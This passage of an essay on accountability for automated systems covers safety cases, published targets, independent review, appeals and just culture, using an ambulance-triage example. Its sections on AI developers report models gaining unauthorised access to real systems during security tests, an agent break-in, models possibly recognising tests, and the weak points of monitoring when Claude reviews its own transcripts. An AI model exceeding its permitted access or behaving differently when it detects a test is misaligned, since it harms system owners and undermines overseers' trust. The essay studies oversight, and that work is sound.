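The first norm is partly about fairness, because people who couldn't have changed an outcome don't deserve punishment for it. It is also practical, since criticism of a threshold is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the threshold.

British government departments have a procedure for this. The senior official in each department, its accounting officer, answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister wants to go ahead with a plan that the official considers improper, unworkable or poor value for money, the official must ask for a written direction. The minister can give one, but then has to answer for the plan. Similarly, the engineer who switched the ambulance software to setting B could have asked the manager to confirm in writing that 60 more misses a year were acceptable. The manager would then have known what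 was in the manual, and it would have been clear who decided.

The second half of the norm is open to abuse, because people can avoid control on purpose. A director can decline to look at the miss figures, and a vendor can write a contract that leaves all the settings to a customer who doesn't understand them. So lack of control should excuse only people who didn't arrange it and couldn't have ended it by asking, and it should excuse them from punishment, not from explaining. The council shouldn't punish a new director for a threshold that her predecessor chose, but she should still have to explain it, because the council needs an explanation from somebody.

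The norm becomes awkward when the forum itself made the decision. If the council funds too few crews for setting A, it has in effect chosen setting B, yet its own committee summons the manager to explain the extra misses. Under the norm, the councillors should explain the budget to voters, and someone else, such as an auditor or an ombudsman, should question the manager.

### A named owner and a written reason

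A reason written before launch can't draw on hindsight, and the attempt to write one may reveal that nobody has a reason. Its fullest form is a safety case, which breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For setting A, these might be:

- On calls like last year's, the software misses no more than 2.7% of life-threatening emergencies.
- It misses no language group's emergencies more often than the handlers did.
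- If it stops, the handlers can rank calls without it.
- If its misses double, the service will notice within a month.

The case must also explain why these claims together are enough. If they leave out something important, such as crews tied up by false alarms, good evidence for all four won't show that the service is safe.

Britain has required safety cases from the operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The law places the duty on a specific organisation, the duty-holder, which may hire consultants to write the case but remains answerable for it. England's health service has long required makers and users of clinical software to write safety cases too, and each must name a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer. AI developers have begun to write similar documents. Anthropic's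 *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, into eight numbered claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

Naming an owner for every decision doesn't help with decisions that nobody has noticed, such as leaving a threshold at its default. Nancy Leveson's method in *Engineering a Safer World* starts from hazards instead. Engineers turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a condition that must always hold. They then identify who must enforce it, from the legislature and the regulator down to the operator, and what information each needs.

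| Safety constraint | Who must enforce it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Callers in danger must not wait unmarked | Manager, through the threshold | Misses each month, by language |
| Handlers must be able to work without the software | Head of operations, through rosters and drills | Results of unannounced drills |
| An update must not change the balance of errors unnoticed | Vendor before release, manager afterwards | The new version's results on the service's past calls |
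| A crew must be free for urgent calls | Council, through the budget | How often every crew is busy |

For each row, the engineers ask how enforcement could fail. Somebody might not act, take a harmful action, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. The engineers also ask whether that person could misunderstand the system. For Uber's test cars, the method would have produced the constraint that somebody must be ready to brake whenever the car suppresses its own braking. The map would have shown that only one tired or distracted operator was enforcing it, and that supervisors seldom looked at the videos.

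An urgent repair is harder to fit into such a scheme. If the vendor can quickly fix the noise filter that hid callers' wheezing, people with asthma shouldn't have to wait weeks for a revised safety case. A senior clinician could approve the fix in one signed paragraph, with the approval expiring after two weeks so that the emergency exemption doesn't become permanent.

### Do safety cases look for the wrong evidence?

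In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led Britain's Nimrod Review (2009), condemned a culture of "paper safety". He found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and misjudged the hazard of fuel leaking near a hot pipe, which probably destroyed the aircraft.

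Leveson has generalized the criticism, arguing that people whose task is to make the case that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. A hazard analyst's task, by contrast, is to find out how the system could kill someone.

Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a fault in how people write them. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, written by people who know the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, requires people writing a safety case to argue for it and also search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail.

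The fourth claim about setting A shows the difference this can make. An author who wants to support it can point out that the software counts misses and sounds an alarm at seven in a month. An author looking for defeaters would calculate how often that alarm would detect a doubled miss rate. Setting A normally misses three or four calls a month, so a doubled rate would produce six or seven, and the alarm would sound in the first month only about half the time. A lower threshold would detect the doubling more often, but would also set off the alarm in many ordinary months. The claim is false as written, and the service should either allow more time to detect a doubling or count near-misses as well.

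Barrett and colleagues worry that developers under pressure can now have AI write a coherent safety case that nobody understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement" showing that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The statement must also list what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the idea on two scenarios, including one about a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding agent. They found that it changed the design as well as the paperwork, but they haven't yet tested whether it can be used to distinguish a manager who understands the safety case from one who has rehearsed.

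These replies address much of the criticism, but a team that wants its product approved can also write defeaters that are easy to answer. The search for faults will probably go better if the people doing it benefit from finding one, or at least lose nothing.

### Publishing the targets

People need to know about a risk before they can object to it, and councils need to see ambulance services' targets to compare them. England already sets its ambulance services a public target of reaching the most urgent calls in seven minutes on average, and publishes their actual response times. A service that ranks calls with software could also publish how many life-threatening calls it expects to miss and how many false alarms it accepts in return, with separate figures for callers speaking a second language.

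An earlier English target required ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), described services whose records contained a suspicious number of responses just under eight minutes, which suggests that staff had adjusted some of the times.

A published miss rate would be at least as easy to manipulate. If the staff who label past calls decide that 50 of setting B's 100 misses weren't life-threatening, the reported rate will fall from 5% to 2.6% without making any caller safer. Publishing false alarms as well stops a service from hiding the additional false alarms caused by a lower threshold, but it doesn't stop staff from relabelling misses. To prevent that, clinicians from another service would have to label a random sample of the calls.

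Publishing the phrases that raise a call's ranking might also lead some people with minor complaints to use them. The service can avoid this by publishing its error rates but not the model's inner workings, since residents need to know how often it fails more than how it weighs a word such as "chest".

Publishing accurate figures could also do harm. A second-language caller who reads that setting B misses 10% of emergencies reported by callers like them may decide not to phone at all, which is far more dangerous than phoning. But keeping the figure secret would protect the service more than it would protect callers. It would be better to publish it with something callers can use, such as a phone number that goes straight to a human handler.

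### Independent checks

People are poor judges of their own work, especially when their pay depends on the result. This is why outside auditors check companies' accounts and regulators check an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. AI developers have only recently begun to let outsiders examine their safety evidence.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and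 weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report couldn't have discovered because Anthropic had left out the examples that led the reviewers to this view.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since offered better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

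Two METR reviews followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

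That is a hard case for both publication and review. If Anthropic is right about the evidence, publishing it could speed up the development that the assessment was meant to monitor. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic is wrong or is protecting a commercial lead. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent omission, but readers still have to trust METR. A regulator with no stake in the company could read the unredacted version on their behalf.

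Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority.

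The objection about ties is serious but not decisive, because METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. It has also had some effect, since when METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, it expected the company to revise the public version. The objection about authority is harder to answer. METR can criticise a decision to use a model but can't stop it, and a company that disliked the criticism could end the arrangement. A voluntary reviewer can make a developer's reasons better known without giving the public any power over the decision.

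### The dismissals at OpenAI

Independent reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

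The three dispute the company's account in a letter and in separate posts. Korbak says he was told verbally, but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT staff to remove it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three worry that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

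OpenAI says an investigation found that all three employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It also denies abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

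Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets needs rules about who may share what, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. But an employee who hears only a vague reason can't contest it, and colleagues can't tell which conduct to avoid, so the cautious ones may stop talking to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce that fear without publishing personnel files by giving each person written reasons, letting someone outside its management hear an appeal, and agreeing with METR beforehand on what staff may discuss.

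### Explanation, appeal and remedy

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, grounds the fifth norm in what it means to act for reasons. People whose actions affect others implicitly claim that they could justify those actions to them, so they owe an answer when someone asks. Others may ask on an affected person's behalf, which matters when that person is dead. Cooper and colleagues would let lawyers, advocacy groups and journalists do so.

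English health care providers have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. After a serious incident, they must tell the patient or family what happened and apologise. Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, lets patients and families appeal by demanding an urgent review from a different clinical team. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis after staff failed to act on her parents' concerns.

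An appeal in an emergency has to work within minutes. Suppose callers whom setting A leaves unmarked can ask for an immediate call from a nurse, and 5% of them do, including half of the 40 whose lives are in danger. The nurses would make about 4,500 calls a year, or 12 a day, and one in 225 would reach someone in danger. That is ten times the rate they would get by picking unmarked callers at random, which is one in about 2,250.

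But confident people complain more. If second-language callers don't understand the offer or don't like to insist, most of the benefit will go to callers the software already serves better. So the nurse should also phone some callers who haven't asked, chosen partly by how often the software misses people like them.

Explaining an individual ranking can be impossible. Farrell and colleagues note that rule-based systems, such as the triage prototype that applies clinicians' rules, are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned systems tend to handle large and varied problems better. Suppose a rule-based ranking would miss 60 emergencies a year, all of them explainable, while the learned model would miss 40, none of them explainable. Requiring explanations would then mean 20 more missed emergencies a year and about two more deaths.

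Most callers would probably prefer the learned model, and using it seems reasonable. If it misses someone, the service can still tell the family when the call came in, how the model ranked it, who chose the threshold, and why the service preferred a model that nobody can fully explain. The service shouldn't give them a plausible explanation of the ranking that no one has checked.

A remedy can take forms other than money. For the woman whose mother died waiting, it may include an apology and proof that the service has corrected the fault. Second-language callers as a group need a lower miss rate, which compensating individual families doesn't provide.

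### Learning from failures

An organisation that hides its failures is likely to repeat them, and others that use the same software may too. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. NASA receives the reports instead of the regulator so that pilots don't have to confess to the body that might punish them.

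In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth incident in August while preparing transcripts for an independent review by METR, before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found nothing else as serious.

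No team of people could read that many transcripts, but a model that reviews other versions of itself may share their blind spots. An outside team could check for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within a month, before it had finished its analysis. Acting early was sensible for obvious security faults, though a quick repair can leave people less eager to find the deeper cause.

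Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews after a failure. Reviewers ask what made a mistake likely and don't punish whoever made it, because staff who expect punishment keep quiet. But if someone died and a manager had concealed test results, a review that produces only a list of process improvements is an insult to the victim's relatives.

"Just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason helped to develop in the 1990s, is meant to keep people honest about mistakes without excusing everything they do. It became part of European aviation law in 2014. It protects staff for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. For example, it would protect a call handler who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, but not one who ignores calls to watch a film.

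Many cases fall between honest error and recklessness. James Reason suggested asking whether someone with similar training might have done the same in the same situation. Most people would not protect Rafaela Vasquez from punishment, but she wasn't the only Uber operator to break the phone rule, and punishing one might only teach the others to hide their phones better. It also matters who decides what counts as reckless, since a manager who never read the manual has an interest in blaming a handler.

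There is fair evidence that protecting people who report problems increases reporting. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidential, penalty-free reporting in 2001, reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, probably because controllers had become more willing to report rather than because the skies had become more dangerous. Results in medicine are less encouraging. Many American hospitals adopted just-culture programmes, but fear of punishment remained one of the worst-scoring areas in national surveys of their staff, so announcing a policy may not change what employees expect.

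Evidence that just culture makes people safer is weaker. Aviation has become much safer while using it, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. A rise in reports can't prove that safety has improved, because the number of reports measures how much people disclose rather than how often things go wrong. The case for just culture therefore rests mainly on the plausible idea that an organisation can't fix problems it doesn't know about.

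Repairs can also do harm. Suppose that after each missed emergency the ambulance service adds a rule that marks similar calls urgent, and that a typical rule prevents two misses a year but causes 400 false alarms. On the earlier assumptions, two misses lead to 0.2 deaths and 400 false alarms to 0.4. Each rule would seem like an improvement, but together the rules would cause more deaths than they prevented. The service therefore has to test a repair against all its calls, including those from people who never complained.

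### Individuals, organisations and whole systems

The oldest norms for engineers appeal to the individual's conscience. Ruster quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who announced in 1947 that he would publish nothing that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". As a famous professor, Wiener could refuse safely. An engineer at the ambulance service who refuses to switch to setting B may lose the job to someone who will, so norms for individuals need organisations that make it safe to follow them.

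Norms for organisations have a different weakness, which is that an organisation can easily adopt a policy without following it. Ruster describes a study of large American companies in the 1990s which found that most had ethics codes but varied widely in how far they put them into practice. The researchers concluded that many of the codes were largely symbolic. An ambulance service could similarly name an owner for every threshold but choose people too junior to change anything.

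*Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems* (Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero, 2026) traces an outcome through the whole system by function, meaning the part that each person or machine plays and what it passes to the next. It distinguishes three levels of responsibility: building a sound system, verifying it, and using it. In the ambulance service, a speech recogniser might mistranscribe a caller's accented speech. The ranking model would then receive the wrong words, the threshold would leave the call unmarked, and the handler would follow the ranking. Tracing the functions would lead an inquiry to the recogniser, which it might never examine if it began with the handler.

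This approach can find faults without first deciding who is guilty, even when nobody is. It deliberately doesn't assign moral blame, which limits it as a norm, because someone can contribute greatly to an outcome without having a large duty to prevent it. The handler's actions may be as necessary to a death as the manager's, although only the manager could have chosen setting A. Di Stasio and colleagues want contributions to be measurable but leave the formal method for later work. They also observe that who must verify a system depends on political decisions, so tracing contributions may show that nobody had that task.

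Buddeberg takes up that problem. She follows the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everyone shares responsibility for noticing problems, discussing them, and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who thought a focus on liability lets people excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, pointing to their employer, or saying one person can't change anything. Young's model extends responsibility to those who take part in, or benefit from, an unjust arrangement. Setting B protects majority-language callers better than the handlers did, but second-language callers worse, so on this view the majority has some duty to press for a change.

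When everyone shares a responsibility, it can easily happen that nobody acts on it. Buddeberg responds that shared responsibility supplements individual responsibility and includes getting tasks assigned. But her account has no fixed body to which people must answer, so it can't replace a council or court that can impose consequences. It is most useful where the other norms can't yet be applied. For example, somebody has to notice that the service has never measured its miss rate among second-language callers before anyone can name an owner for that rate.

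### Where the norms conflict

If the ambulance service adopted all six norms, its arrangements might look like this.

| Norm | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Authority | The medical director chooses the threshold, and the council answers for the number of crews |
| Owner and reason | The director signs a page explaining why 60 fewer misses justify 5,000 more false alarms |
| Publication | The service publishes expected and actual errors every quarter, with separate figures for second-language callers |
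| Independent check | Clinicians from another service label a sample of calls and look for faults |
| Explanation, appeal and remedy | Callers can ask for a nurse, and families receive a written account |
| Learning from failures | Handlers report problems in confidence, and the vendor tests each repair on past calls |

An independent check takes time, and callers may die while the reviewers work. On the earlier figures, there is an 80% chance that setting A would cut misses from 100 to 40 a year, and a 20% chance that a hidden fault would raise them to 250. Suppose a review lasting *m* months would certainly find any fault, and that without a review the fault would go unnoticed all year. The expected misses in the first year are then:

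- with no review, 82;
- with a review before launch, 52 + 4*m*;
- with a review while the software is in use, 52 + 2.5*m*.

A review before launch is worth waiting for if it takes less than seven and a half months. Reviewing the software while it is in use is still better, provided that the reviewers can have it switched off. The reviewers should have a deadline in either case, since each month they take adds between two and four expected misses. The case for waiting would be stronger if the service couldn't easily go back to ranking calls by hand.

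Naming an owner for a reliability decision can discourage reporting. A director who has accepted 40 misses a year has a reason not to look hard for more. The service can weaken that incentive by having the outside clinicians count the misses, and by judging the director on whether her decision was reasonable when she made it and how quickly she corrected it.

Confidential reporting can conflict with a family's right to an explanation. Suppose a man with chest pain dies after waiting an hour for an ambulance. A call handler admits in confidence that she thought the software had ranked his call wrongly, but she didn't override it because her supervisor discouraged overrides. If the service gives her statement to the widow's lawyer, other handlers may stop reporting. If it keeps everything secret, the widow won't learn why her husband waited. The service can withhold the handler's name and exact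 words while telling the widow that staff felt unable to override the software because a supervisor discouraged it. In a small control room, though, the widow may still be able to identify the handler by finding out who was on shift.
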